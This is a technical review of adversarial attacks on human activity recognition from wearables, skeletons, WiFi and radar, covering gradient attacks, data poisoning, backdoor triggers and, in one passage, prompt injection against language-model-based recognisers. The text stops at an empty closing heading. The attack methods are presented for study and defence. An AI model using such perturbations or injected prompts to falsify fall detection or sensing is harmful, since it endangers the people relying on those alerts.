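# Adversarial robustness of human activity recognition from wearables, skeletons, WiFi and radar

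## What the four kinds of sensor record and what an adversarial perturbation is

Human activity recognition (HAR) uses machine learning to identify what a person is doing, such as walking, sitting or falling, from a short stretch of sensor data. The sensor can be on the body, in a watch or phone, or across the room, in a camera, WiFi router or small radar. As with other machine-learning classifiers, a small, carefully chosen change to the input data can make a HAR model give the wrong label. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. A model is robust to the extent that its labels stay correct despite the change.

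In much of the research on these perturbations, researchers edit stored data. An attacker in someone's home may not be able to do that, and may have to act through the person's body, the furniture or the radio waves in the room. Whether a failure found on stored data still occurs under those conditions depends a good deal on the sensor, so this section first explains the four kinds of system.

Several of these sensors are already in everyday use. If an Apple Watch detects a hard fall and the wearer then stays still for about a minute, it taps the wrist, sounds an alarm and tries to call emergency services, according to Apple. The feature is on by default for users who give their age as 55 or over. In August 2026 the American internet provider Comcast opened WiFi motion sensing to existing customers with recent routers, who have to opt in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The feature detects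 changes in the radio signal between the router and another connected device, and notifies the customer that something moved without identifying the activity (Comcast, 2026). It cannot always tell a pet from a person, according to an older Comcast support page written when the feature was a preview. The WiFi standard now covers sensing too, through the 802.11bf amendment, published on September 26, 2025, according to the IEEE 802.11 Working Group. The amendment applies to licence-exempt bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz (ANSI, *IEEE 802.11bf-2025*). It fixes the format of the measurement reports but leaves the sensing algorithms to manufacturers, so two compliant products could fail in different ways (*Wi-Fi*, 2025). Qualcomm and MediaTek are building 802.11bf into newer chips, according to The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors*.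 Companies also sell radar fall detectors for homes and care facilities. *Fall Detection in Elderly People*, a systematic review by Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2025), found the best performance among sensors that people do not wear and hybrids of worn and unworn ones.

### From event to label

One chain describes all four kinds of system. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, set it out in November 2026 for WiFi, and noted that it fits cameras, lidar and radar equally well:

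event → physical signal → measurement → features → label

The event is what happens in the world. The physical signal is what reaches the sensor as a result, such as a force on the wrist, light or a radio wave. The sensor turns that signal into a set of numbers, the measurement M. Software then computes features Φ(M), and a classifier g assigns the label g(Φ(M)). In a deep neural network the last two steps are not clearly separate, because the network learns its own features from data that may have had very little processing.

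A fall is a convenient example to trace through this chain. It usually takes 0.45 to 0.85 seconds, according to *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm*. Researchers generally split it into three phases, which *Event-Centered Data Segmentation in Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms* describes as the uncontrolled descent, the impact, and the time afterwards when the person lies or sits on the ground.

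### Motion sensors on the body

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) is a chip that measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes and rotation around them, often with a magnetometer that measures the magnetic field. An accelerometer lying on a table reads 1 g because the table holds it up against gravity. When the wearer falls, the sensor loses part of its support and the reading drops, then jumps at impact. In the experiments in *Wearable Fall Detection System with Real-Time Localization and Notification Capabilities*, total acceleration went below 0.8 g as the person fell and above 1.4 g when they hit the ground.

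*Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual processing as filtering out high-frequency noise, bringing the channels to a common scale and cutting the stream into windows. Each window is an array of T time steps by D channels, which the classifier maps to one label from a fixed list.

Fall detectors vary in how much they process the sensor signal. The smartwatch detector of Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, does almost no processing. Its wrist-only version takes raw acceleration on three axes, sampled every 32 milliseconds, in windows of 128 samples, so each window covers about four seconds and contains 384 numbers. A fall of typical length fills only about 14 to 27 of the 128 time steps. Taheri, Salehi and Kim (2026), in *Efficient Fall Detection from Wrist-Worn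 IMU Signals via Knowledge Distillation*, used six channels (acceleration and rotation) at 20 samples a second, removed frequencies above 8 Hz, and rescaled each channel by its mean and standard deviation in the training data. Their compact wrist-only model reached 95.1% accuracy on two people whose data they had not used in training.

These detectors make many mistakes even without an attacker. Yasmin and colleagues show that hand washing produces peaks in wrist acceleration about as high as those of a fall, 15 to 20 m/s², while an accelerometer on the hip records no comparable spike. They therefore combined the two positions, which helped in the laboratory but still left many false alarms at home. Four people over 60 who wore this combined detector for three hours a day averaged between 15 and 21 false alarms daily. Four others, using a model that the team had retrained on users' corrections,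 averaged two to four. The difference is large, though the groups are very small. Cai and colleagues cite a 42.4% drop in accuracy when users, devices or sensor positions differ from those in training. An adversarial perturbation differs from these errors because somebody has searched for it, but the models it acts on often have thin margins already.

### Skeletons

Skeleton-based recognition starts from the positions of body joints. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its view, usually with infrared light, and software fits a simplified body to those measurements. A pose estimator, which is a neural network, finds the joints in ordinary video instead. Both methods produce two or three coordinates per joint for each frame. Microsoft's second Kinect, a depth camera used to record many of the research datasets, tracks 25 joints at 30 frames a second, so four seconds of movement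 produce 120 frames × 25 joints × 3 coordinates = 9,000 numbers.

A human can easily recognise a fall in this array because the head and hips drop by about a metre in under a second and the spine turns from vertical to horizontal. Before classification, software commonly moves the origin to the hips or spine and turns the body to face a standard direction, so that the person's position in the room does not matter. The classifier is often a graph network, which treats joints as nodes and bones as links.

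Two features of this pipeline matter for attacks. First, the joint coordinates constrain each other, because the distance from elbow to wrist stays the same from frame to frame and knees bend only one way. Accelerometer samples don't show such obvious anatomical constraints. Second, the coordinates are the output of an algorithm, often a learned one, so a change to someone's clothing or to the video can affect the activity label only by changing the joint positions that the algorithm estimates.

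### WiFi

A WiFi signal reaches the receiver along many paths, one direct and the others via walls, furniture and people. The copies arriving along these paths add up, reinforcing each other at some frequencies and partly cancelling at others. When a person moves, some path lengths change, which changes the strength of the combined signal across frequencies. Kortz and colleagues write the channel as the sum of a static part, from the direct path and the walls, and an event part, from reflections off the moving body.

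The receiver has to know this channel anyway in order to decode data. Every packet opens with a known sequence, the long training field (LTF). The receiver compares what arrived with what the sender must have transmitted, and the ratio is the channel state information (CSI). Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, define it for one packet as a complex array

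H ∈ ℂ^(Nr × Nt × K),

with Nr receive antennas, Nt transmit antennas and K subcarriers, the narrow frequency slots into which WiFi divides its band. The size of each complex entry states how much the channel weakened the signal on that antenna pair and subcarrier, and its angle states the phase shift. Sensing systems typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 such arrays a second. A half-second fall at the lower rate leaves 500 of them, in which amplitude and phase first fluctuate quickly and then settle at new values, since a body on the floor reflects differently from one that stands.

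Raw CSI contains noise, and small differences between the sender's and receiver's clocks add phase errors unrelated to the room. Software therefore corrects the phase, removes noise, and filters and normalises the signal. Some systems pass the cleaned amplitudes straight to a convolutional or recurrent network. Others first apply a short-time Fourier transform, which splits the signal into brief slices and computes the frequencies in each, so that the network receives a picture of speeds over time. Those frequencies come from the Doppler effect, which radar also relies on.

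### Radar and the Doppler shift

When a body moves towards a radar at speed v, the path out and back shortens by 2v metres every second. Each wavelength λ of shortening adds one cycle to the echo, so the frequency of the echo rises by

f_D = 2v/λ.

At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, and a body moving at 1 m/s shifts the signal by about 33 Hz. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for millimetre-wave radar, the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres and the same movement shifts the signal by about 510 Hz. An observation that lasts a tenth of a second can separate frequencies about 10 Hz apart, which corresponds to speeds 0.3 m/s apart at 5 GHz but only 0.02 m/s apart at 77 GHz. In a fall, the arms, torso and legs move at different speeds, and a radar can resolve them into a detailed pattern over time, called the micro-Doppler signature. A WiFi sender and receiver usually stand in different places, so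 the factor of two in the Doppler shift is only an upper limit, and a person who moves so that the total path length stays constant produces no shift.

Most radars in sensing research transmit chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, give the derivation. A chirp that starts at frequency f₀ has the frequency f₀ + St at time t, where S is the slope. An echo from distance d comes back after a delay τ = 2d/c, with c the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the radar mixes the two signals to obtain their difference, the beat frequency:

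f_IF = Sτ = 2dS/c.

The radar measures distance as a beat frequency. With a chirp slope of 60 MHz per microsecond, for instance, a person 3 metres away produces a beat of 1.2 MHz.

Three Fourier transforms then extract distance, speed and angle. The first runs along the samples within a chirp and separates the beat frequencies, which give the distances. The second runs across successive chirps and measures speed from the steady rotation of the echo's phase. If chirps are 100 microseconds apart, a body at 1 m/s moves only a tenth of a millimetre between them, which is too little to change the measured distance but turns the phase by about 18 degrees at 77 GHz. The third runs across the receiving antennas and gives the angle. The classifier may receive maps of range against speed or angle, a micro-Doppler picture, or a point cloud, which lists the strongest reflections with their positions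 in space. A fall appears as a burst of high speeds that ends abruptly, while the reflections sink towards the floor if the antennas can measure height.

Range resolution is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the signal's bandwidth. A radar that sweeps 4 GHz can separate reflectors 4 centimetres apart. A 20 MHz WiFi channel has a resolution of 7.5 metres, wider than most rooms, which is why Gopalakrishnan and Hailes regard timing on such a channel as too coarse for fine indoor sensing.

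The four pipelines produce arrays that differ in size by a factor of almost a thousand. The first row of the table describes the wrist-only detector of Yasmin and colleagues, and the other rows assume common settings.

| Sensor | Physical signal | Array for about four seconds | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist accelerometer | Forces on the wrist | 128 samples × 3 axes | 384 |
| Skeleton | Visible or infrared light | 120 frames × 25 joints × 3 coordinates | 9,000 |
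| Millimetre-wave radar | Echoes of the radar's own chirps | 40 frames × 64 distances × 64 speeds | 163,840 |
| WiFi | Radio waves over many paths | 4,000 packets × 3 antenna pairs × 30 subcarriers | 360,000 (complex) |

### The definition of an adversarial perturbation

Let x be the array that reaches the classifier, y the correct label, and f_k(x) the score that the model gives to label k. An adversarial perturbation is an array δ of the same shape as x. In the formulation that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use, the perturbed input x′ = x + δ has to satisfy two conditions:

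‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and arg max_k f_k(x′) ≠ y.

In words, the change is no larger than a budget ε, and a wrong label now gets the highest score. This attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for one particular label, such as "sitting" in place of "falling".

The norm ‖δ‖_p measures the size of the change, and the choice of p determines which changes count as small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so a budget of 0.1 allows every number in the array to move by up to 0.1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits total energy, which an attacker can concentrate in a few entries or spread across many. Radio research often expresses energy as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) in decibels, where −20 dB means that the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power. None of these measures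 accounts for the physical constraints of bodies or rooms, so a perturbation that stretches a forearm for a single frame can be tiny in all of them.

To find δ, an attacker who knows the model's internals can use its gradient. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. For small changes,

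L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to input i. If no entry may move by more than ε, the sum is largest when each one moves by the full ε in the direction of its own slope. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

It takes one gradient computation. Its weak point is the approximation, because the slopes of a deep network change as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and computing the slopes afresh each time:

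x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(g⁽ᵗ⁾) ).

After each step, the projection Π pulls the result back inside the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, it clips every entry to within ε of its original value. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget, and attackers may repeat it from several such points. It finds perturbations that FGSM misses, so withstanding FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness. For a targeted attack, the same procedure reduces the loss for the desired label. Both methods come from image recognition, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes note that gradient attacks of this family remain the most widely used in wireless sensing too.

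### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows where the power of these methods comes from. Take a fall detector with the 384 inputs of the smartwatch window and a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₈₄x₃₈₄ + b,

where a positive score means a fall. Suppose every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may move each input by 0.1. One input then shifts the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. But the attacker picks the direction of each move to match the sign of its weight, so that all the shifts point the same way, and together they come to 384 × 0.005 = 1.92.

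Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.005 × √384, or about 0.1. Suppose the score is the log-odds of a fall and a real fall scores 1, a probability of 73%. The noise would leave the probability at around 71 to 75%. The aligned change lowers the score to −0.92 and the probability to 28%, so the detector misses the fall. The aligned change has √384, or nearly 20, times the effect of the noise. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which suggests that the much larger arrays of WiFi and radar may be more vulnerable, although larger arrays usually come with smaller weights and their entries are far from independent. Deep networks are not linear either, but over small distances they are often close enough to linear for FGSM to work.

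A model's tolerance of noise is therefore also poor evidence of its adversarial robustness, because an attacker does not choose changes at random. Taheri and colleagues added slight random noise, rescaling and offsets to their training data. This is a sensible way to help the detector cope with small, ordinary differences between recordings, but it does not test the detector against an attack.

The physical size of a 0.1 change depends on how the data are processed. In raw acceleration, it is 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of g and far below the 15 to 20 m/s² of a fall. After the kind of rescaling that Taheri and colleagues apply, it is a tenth of a channel's standard deviation, which is a larger physical change on channels that vary more. Two studies with the same ε may therefore have allowed very different physical perturbations.

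An attacker who changes a live stream also has to match the timing of the window, because the effect reaches 1.92 only if each change is multiplied by the weight it was chosen for. If the detector's window starts one sample earlier than the attacker assumed, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring weight instead, and the effect falls back to about 0.1 where the signs of the weights follow no regular pattern. An attack that edits a stored window avoids this problem. In the app of Yasmin and colleagues, overlapping windows slide along the stream, and the software reports a fall only when the average of ten consecutive probabilities exceeds 0.5. To hide a fall, an attacker has to keep that average down as the same samples move through the window, so misclassifying one window may not be enough.

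These complications arise from where in the chain the change enters. In a digital attack, the attacker adds δ to the measurement or the features just before the classifier and can set each entry freely. A physical attack changes the event, the physical signal or the sensor, and δ is whatever remains of that change after measurement and processing. A filter like the one Taheri and colleagues use would remove any part of a wrist vibration that the sensor recorded at 9 Hz. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes point out that in WiFi, a disturbance sent by radio may not map linearly onto the model's input because of quantisation, filtering and the many paths through the room. The attacker then has to find a physical action whose result, after measurement and processing, still resembles the δ computed from the gradient.

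## Where an attacker can reach each system and what the attacker must know

The attack surface of a HAR system is the set of points where someone can alter the signal, the data or the model. A threat model describes one attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits, and it must be specific enough to test. For example, a neighbour with one radio transmitter and no knowledge of the classifier wants a WiFi detector to label a fall as sitting down, without disturbing the household's internet connection. If the neighbour has malware on the router instead, the attack no longer depends on the transmitter or the walls, and it becomes much easier. Two papers can therefore report the same attack success rate for problems of very different difficulty.

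### Entry points

Let p be the physical signal that an event produces and S the sensor, so that the measurement is S(p). To get the effect of a digital perturbation δ, a physical attacker needs a disturbance a for which

S(p + a) ≈ S(p) + δ.

For many δ no such a exists. The options depend on where along the chain the attacker can get in.

The earliest entry point is the body. Anyone can walk or sit down differently without equipment, but a person can hardly bring each joint to the exact position that a digital perturbation specifies, as Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*. In radio sensing, an attacker can also change the room. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by whether they act on the sensed target, the signal source or the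 channel. The attacks on the target include tags that absorb radar waves, reflect them or change their polarisation. An attacker only has to put such a tag in the right place, although most research on these tags concerns cars. Kortz and colleagues used a metasurface, a panel whose reflection the attacker controls electronically, to imitate whole activities at a WiFi receiver, even when the attacker could not observe the victim's channel.

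An attacker can also interfere with the medium between the event and the sensor. For WiFi and radar, this requires a transmitter in range. A crude transmitter can overwhelm the sensor with noise, and Han and colleagues also describe forged signals that make a system detect targets that do not exist. WiFi encryption does not prevent this, because the LTF at the start of each packet is public and the receiver measures the channel before it decrypts anything. Light sources can interfere with cameras. Loud sound can interfere with wearables, even though the body carries motion straight to the chip. The chip measures acceleration through the displacement of a tiny suspended mass, and sound near the mass's resonant frequency can shake it.

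An attacker who can open the device or replace its firmware controls S and can report any measurement. Outsiders usually can't. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026), which presents an attack system named GRAW, calls digital attacks on WiFi sensing impractical because the receiver computes the CSI internally, beyond the attacker's control. This is right for an attacker outside the device, but less convincing for malware on the router or for a receiver that forwards its CSI to another computer for classification.

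An attacker can also edit the data in software after the sensor records it, using malware on a phone or intercepting the data on its way to a server. In skeleton systems, the attacker can alter the video before pose estimation or the joint coordinates after it. Most digital experiments assume this kind of access, but an attacker who controls the phone could often just delete a fall alert, which is simpler than fooling the classifier. A perturbation is useful mainly when the attacker can reach the data but not the result, for example because a cloud service does the classification.

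The last entry point is the training data. Here the attacker leaves the live signal alone and changes g, the classifier itself.

| Entry point | Wearable IMU | Skeleton | WiFi | Millimetre-wave radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and room | A changed movement, or somebody else wearing or shaking the device | A changed movement or clothing, in view of the camera | A changed movement, or a controllable reflector in the room | A changed movement, or a tag on the body or in the radar's view |
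| Medium | A loud sound source close to the device | A light source in the camera's view | A radio in range, or control of the sender | A transmitter in the radar's band and view; precise forgery also needs the timing of the chirps |
| Sensor | Physical access or altered firmware | Physical access to the camera or altered firmware | Control of the receiver's firmware | Physical access to the radar or altered firmware |
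| Software path | Malware on the phone or watch, or interception on the way to the cloud | Access to the video or to the joint coordinates | Malware on the router or on the computer that receives the CSI | Access to the computer that processes the echoes |
| Training data | An account as a data contributor | A way to add sequences to the training set | A part in collecting, labelling or training | A part in collecting, labelling or training |

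### Outsiders, owners and the people being sensed

An outsider, such as a burglar or a stalker, can typically attack only through the medium, unless malware gives them access to the software path. The device's owner already has that access and may have a motive to use it. For example, a customer whose insurer rewards exercise gains if their phone records walking while they sit.

The person being sensed controls their own movement and sometimes nothing else. They may not own the sensor or have agreed to be sensed, since radio passes through walls. Perturbing the signal is then a form of self-defence, and GRAW's designers present it for this purpose. A burglar would use much the same technique but has different requirements. A resident who wants privacy can accept any wrong label and may not care whether the operator notices, but needs the protection to work nearly all day. A burglar may need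 one particular label for one minute.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and injected prompts

An adversarial perturbation exploits errors that a trained model already makes, without changing the model, whereas poisoning creates new errors during training. In the simplest form of poisoning, label flipping, the attacker submits genuine sensor data with wrong labels.

Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022), in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, considered a company that collects training data from the phones of volunteers, some of whom deliberately mislabel their data. They assumed an attacker with extensive knowledge of the training process, but the attack they tested needed none of it, because it gave random wrong labels to randomly chosen samples. On UCI HAR, a public dataset of 30 people carrying smartphones, the accuracy of a small neural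 network fell from 94% to 77% with 5% of labels flipped and to 39% with 15%. The team then replaced each label with the most common one among the nine most similar samples in a small trusted dataset, which brought accuracy back to 91%.

Flipping 15% of the labels cut a random forest's score from 92% to 56%. The drop is surprisingly large, because a random forest averages many decision trees and normally copes well with scattered errors. It would be good for someone to repeat the experiment before designers rely on the figures.

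Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, found a milder effect with millimetre-wave radar. They recorded 25 volunteers making six hand movements, such as pushing, pulling and sliding left, and tested in a room that was not in the training data. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduced accuracy from 96–98% to about 70%. They note that the people who record and label the data can mislabel it, that the operator can buy or download data that somebody else has mislabelled, and that an outside firm that trains the model can poison it. Wrong labels are also harder to spot in radar data than in photos, because a person can see at once that a photo of a cat is labelled "dog" but cannot easily interpret a heatmap of a push or a pull.

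Singha and colleagues' defence needs no trusted data. It compares each label with those of the 250 most similar samples and relies on the samples where they agree. Accuracy stayed above 90% with 40% of labels flipped, and even with 80% flipped when the flips were random. This is possible because random flips spread the wrong labels over several movements. If 80% of a movement's labels are spread evenly over five wrong ones, each wrong label gets 16% and the correct one keeps 20%, so the correct label is still the most common. An attacker who always changed "push" to "pull" would need to flip only just over half of the pushes to make the wrong label more common. Singha and colleagues found that such fixed swaps hurt their defence more than random flips.

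A backdoor is more selective because the finished model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, a pattern the attacker planted in part of the training data. Zheng and colleagues built one for skeleton recognition, using nodding, bending sideways or crossing the hands as the trigger. They added the movement to 2% of the training sequences, relabelled those sequences as the attacker's chosen class, and recorded people performing actions with the trigger in front of a Kinect. The models assigned the chosen class to 86 to 95% of the recordings with a sideways bend and 82 to 93% of those with crossed hands, but only 50 to 80% of those with a nod. Accuracy on sequences without the trigger hardly changed.

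This attack doesn't require people to move precisely, because the attacker picks a trigger that people can perform and trains the model to accept inexact versions of it. The attacker does need access to the training data well in advance, and has to get false labels past whoever checks them. When Zheng and colleagues left the labels correct and altered only sequences of the chosen class, the success rate rarely got much above 75%, even after they had altered most of that class.

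The attack in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) is an adversarial perturbation by the usual definition, not a backdoor, because the attacker alters neither the training data nor the model. A trained generator computes a separate small change for each window of IMU data before the phone sends it to a cloud service. The attack success rate (the share of altered windows that the classifier gets wrong) was 0.98 on the MotionSense dataset, 0.97 on UCI HAR and 0.91 on a system that identifies people by their gait. The claim that the attack is black-box is also doubtful, because the published algorithm updates the generator with the gradient of a loss that includes the classifier's output, and computing this gradient normally requires access to the classifier's internals.

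Prompt injection affects newer systems in which a large language model does the recognition. Software turns the IMU signal into a written description and combines it with an instruction, and the model answers with an activity. An attacker who can edit that text can change the answer without touching the sensor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AegisAgent*, tried 15 attacks, ranging from adding noise to the signal to replacing the instruction. They assumed the attacker can edit the prompt and knows the whole system.

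IMUGPT-2.0 uses text to generate artificial IMU data for training a classifier, so a corrupted prompt corrupts the training data. This is closer to poisoning than to sending commands to a live detector. In a case study of such prompt attacks, accuracy on three datasets fell from 92%, 88% and 85% to 53%, 48% and 45%. Some of the 15 attacks are also mistakes that an honest user might make, such as typing "siting" for "sitting".

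Wang and colleagues then compared five systems. The attacks turned 59 to 64% of correct predictions into wrong ones, or 27 to 42% when the team added its own defence, which cleans the input and checks the text against the sensor data. The undefended rates are identical across the five systems, to the decimal, and vary only with the language model that assigns the final label, so they are probably not five separate measurements. The language models include GPT-4o and LLaMA-2, which are several generations old. The experiments are decent evidence that attackers can use the text as an entry point, but weaker evidence of how often an attack on a current system would work.

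### Knowledge and transferability

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights. Some black-box attackers can send inputs to the target model and read the labels it returns, while others get no response from it.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, describe the usual way around missing knowledge. The attacker has full access to one system, the source, and can only submit inputs to another, the target. The attacker can compute perturbations on the source and hope that they also fool the target, or use the target's answers to train a surrogate model and attack that. Both routes rely on transferability, of which Sah and Ghasemzadeh distinguish four kinds:

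- Across models: the source and the target learned from the same data but use different algorithms.
- Across users: they learned from different people, each with personal habits of movement.
- Across sensor positions: one learned from a sensor on the wrist, say, and the other from one on the chest.
- Across datasets: the people, sensors, positions and processing may all differ.

The last is the hardest and the most realistic, since manufacturers train on private data. For radio sensing, the list should probably also include the room and the viewing angle. Singha and colleagues' best undefended radar model fell from 98% accuracy to 68% when people stood 45 or 60 degrees off centre. They did not test whether perturbations also become less effective at those angles, but a perturbation computed for one angle would probably work less well at another.

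Sah and Ghasemzadeh found that untargeted attacks transferred between models much better than targeted ones. Using UCI HAR, they computed perturbations on a neural network and applied them to five other kinds of model. They measured success as the percentage of perturbed samples that the attacked model misclassified or, in a targeted attack, assigned to the desired class. An untargeted iterative gradient attack, essentially PGD without the random start, scored 99.8% on the original network and 84 to 90% on the other five. When the attack aimed for the label "sitting", the scores on those five fell to between 25 and 42%. A targeted perturbation has to move the sample into a particular class's region, not just out of the correct one, and those regions differ between models.

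The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, succeeded 100% of the time against its source model but only 7 to 44% of the time against the other models. This makes sense because the attack stops just past the source model's decision boundary, and other models have different boundaries. An attacker who doesn't know the target model therefore needs a larger change, which is easier to detect.

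The experiment is limited evidence about real attacks. Its budget was 0.5 on values that ran from −1 to 1, which is a quarter of the whole range and not a small change. The attack was also applied to 45 summary statistics for each window, so a real attacker would still have to find an acceleration signal that produces the altered statistics and a way to get it into the sensor.

### Five premises

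The argument that HAR is insecure in practice needs five premises:

1. Small changes to the input cause wrong labels.
2. The attacker can produce those changes through a real entry point.
3. The changes work without knowledge of the target model.
4. The attacker can time them to the classifier's window.
5. The changes go unnoticed.

A digital white-box experiment tests only whether small changes to the input cause errors. The attacker is assumed to have the necessary access, knowledge and timing, and a small norm is usually taken as proof that nobody would notice the change. A 98% success rate in such an experiment therefore doesn't show whether the attack would work in any home or only on stored data.

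The evidence that attackers can reach these systems is uneven. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 127 papers and reports success rates of 85 to 98% for digital attacks and 70 to 97% for attacks tested on hardware. The hardware results cover only WiFi and radar, and the review calls physical attacks on wearable IMUs "entirely unvalidated". The two ranges are similar, but the hardware range may be inflated because researchers are more likely to publish a hardware attack that worked. The 97% also seems to come from an experiment in which tags shifted a radar's distance estimates, which is a different task from changing an activity label.

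An attacker may also need to know the classifier's timing, a requirement that gets too little attention. According to the paper on GRAW, an earlier remote attack on WiFi sensing used a surrogate in place of the unknown model, but the attacker still had to know the classifier's window duration, sampling rate and input length. Someone outside the building would have no obvious way to learn these, and GRAW was designed to work without them.

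Whether an attack is noticed depends on who or what is checking the data. Zheng and colleagues explain that in skeleton data, a tiny change to one joint can produce a visible jerk, while a larger change spread smoothly over several joints and frames can pass as natural movement. Judged by a norm, which measures only the size of a change, the second would wrongly seem more noticeable. No one normally looks at the signal from a wearable, so the attack may instead have to get past an automatic check or a wearer who wonders about a strange noise.

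Satisfying one premise can also make another harder to satisfy. A stronger perturbation transfers better and may survive a timing error, but it is easier to spot. Separate papers that each support one premise therefore do not show that an attack would work unless the same perturbation satisfies all the premises at once.

Not every attacker needs to satisfy all five premises, though. The owner of a phone that stores its model locally may be able to extract the model and edit the data, which would satisfy the premises about access, knowledge and timing. Wang and colleagues similarly justify their white-box assumption by noting that developers have published the details of most of the systems they attack, and in some cases the code. A resident who only wants privacy can tolerate being noticed. The neighbour with one radio transmitter, however, has to satisfy every premise with the same signal,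 in the few seconds around the fall.

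## Attacks on acceleration and rotation signals from wearables

For watches and phones, the least tested of the five premises is that an attacker can produce the change through a real entry point. Knowing the size of the changes in physical units would help readers judge whether this is possible, but papers rarely state it.

### The size of a change

Attack budgets usually apply to normalised data. Many studies use min–max scaling, which maps the lowest and highest training values of each channel to fixed limits such as −1 and 1. If a wrist accelerometer's training values range from −2 to 2 g and are scaled to these limits, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of up to 0.2 g, and a budget of 0.5 allows up to 1 g, which equals the acceleration due to gravity.

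The hardware limits how large a reading can be. Typical accelerometers have a maximum of between 2 and 16 g in each direction, and gyroscopes between 250 and 2,000 degrees a second, according to the 2026 survey by Kurniawan and colleagues. The noise of a common phone accelerometer is one or two thousandths of a g. A change of 0.2 g is roughly a hundred times larger than that noise, but small next to a fall.

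Real movement is also smooth. A gradient attack sets the direction of the perturbation separately for each sample, so the perturbation can jump between its highest and lowest values from one sample to the next. At 50 samples a second, that is a 25 Hz vibration, which is far faster than an arm or leg normally moves and which many systems filter out. Requiring smoothness does little to hinder a digital attack, though. The survey describes attacks with a smoothness constraint that succeeded about as often as unconstrained ones and were harder to detect.

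### Acceleration, rotation and gravity

The sensors in an IMU share a rigid case, which links their readings. The accelerometer measures

f = Rᵀ(a − g),

where a is the acceleration of the device, g is the downward pull of gravity, and Rᵀ converts from the room's axes to the device's own. The gyroscope measures ω, the rate at which the device turns. If the device turns without accelerating, only gravity remains in f, and the two readings must satisfy

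df/dt = −ω × f.

In words, gravity moves from one axis of the accelerometer to another exactly as fast as the gyroscope registers a turn.

Suppose a seated person holds their watch flat and still, so the accelerometer reads (0, 0, 1) g and the gyroscope reads zero. An attacker adds 0.1 g to the first axis during the last two seconds of a window, which is within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 g. A tilt of 5.7 degrees would explain the new accelerometer reading, but the gyroscope recorded no rotation. The other explanation is that the watch accelerated sideways at about 1 m/s² for two seconds. It would then have travelled two metres and be moving at 2 m/s, even though the wearer stayed seated.

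Almost any pair of acceleration and rotation readings could come from some path through space, so the link between them reveals an attack only when that path is implausible. This is harder to judge for a runner, whose real accelerations are large, and the link doesn't protect a model that uses only the accelerometer. An attacker could also alter both sensors' readings consistently. None of the digital attacks below requires the readings to be consistent with each other.

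### The fall from 95.1% to 3.4%

In the most quoted result on wearables, *Adar* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2019) reduced the accuracy of a deep neural network from 95.1% to 3.4%, and that of a convolutional network from 93.1% to 16.8%. The survey attributes both results to FGSM and lists the datasets as PAMAP2 and Opportunity, but the paper's abstract attributes them only to "simple evasion attacks". In his blog post on *Adar*, Ramesh Sah describes several gradient methods, including FGSM, and names the dataset as UCI HAPT, a set of smartphone recordings from 30 people.

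The two networks also received different inputs. The one that fell to 3.4% classified 561 features computed from each window, and the attack changed those features rather than the sensor signal. The features depend on each other, so an attack that changes each one separately can produce combinations that no signal has, such as a mean above the maximum. The convolutional network took the signal itself as input, so its result is more relevant to a physical attack. Its accuracy of 16.8% is almost exactly what guessing among six activities would give.

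The survey suggests that time-series classifiers may be inherently more vulnerable than image classifiers, based on the size of these drops. This evidence is weak because the accuracy of undefended image classifiers also falls to nearly zero under strong attacks, and a budget of 0.1 on features isn't comparable with 0.1 on pixels. In Sah's plots, FGSM added noise to the acceleration signal, while the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, followed the shape of the signal more closely.

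### Transfer between people, positions and datasets

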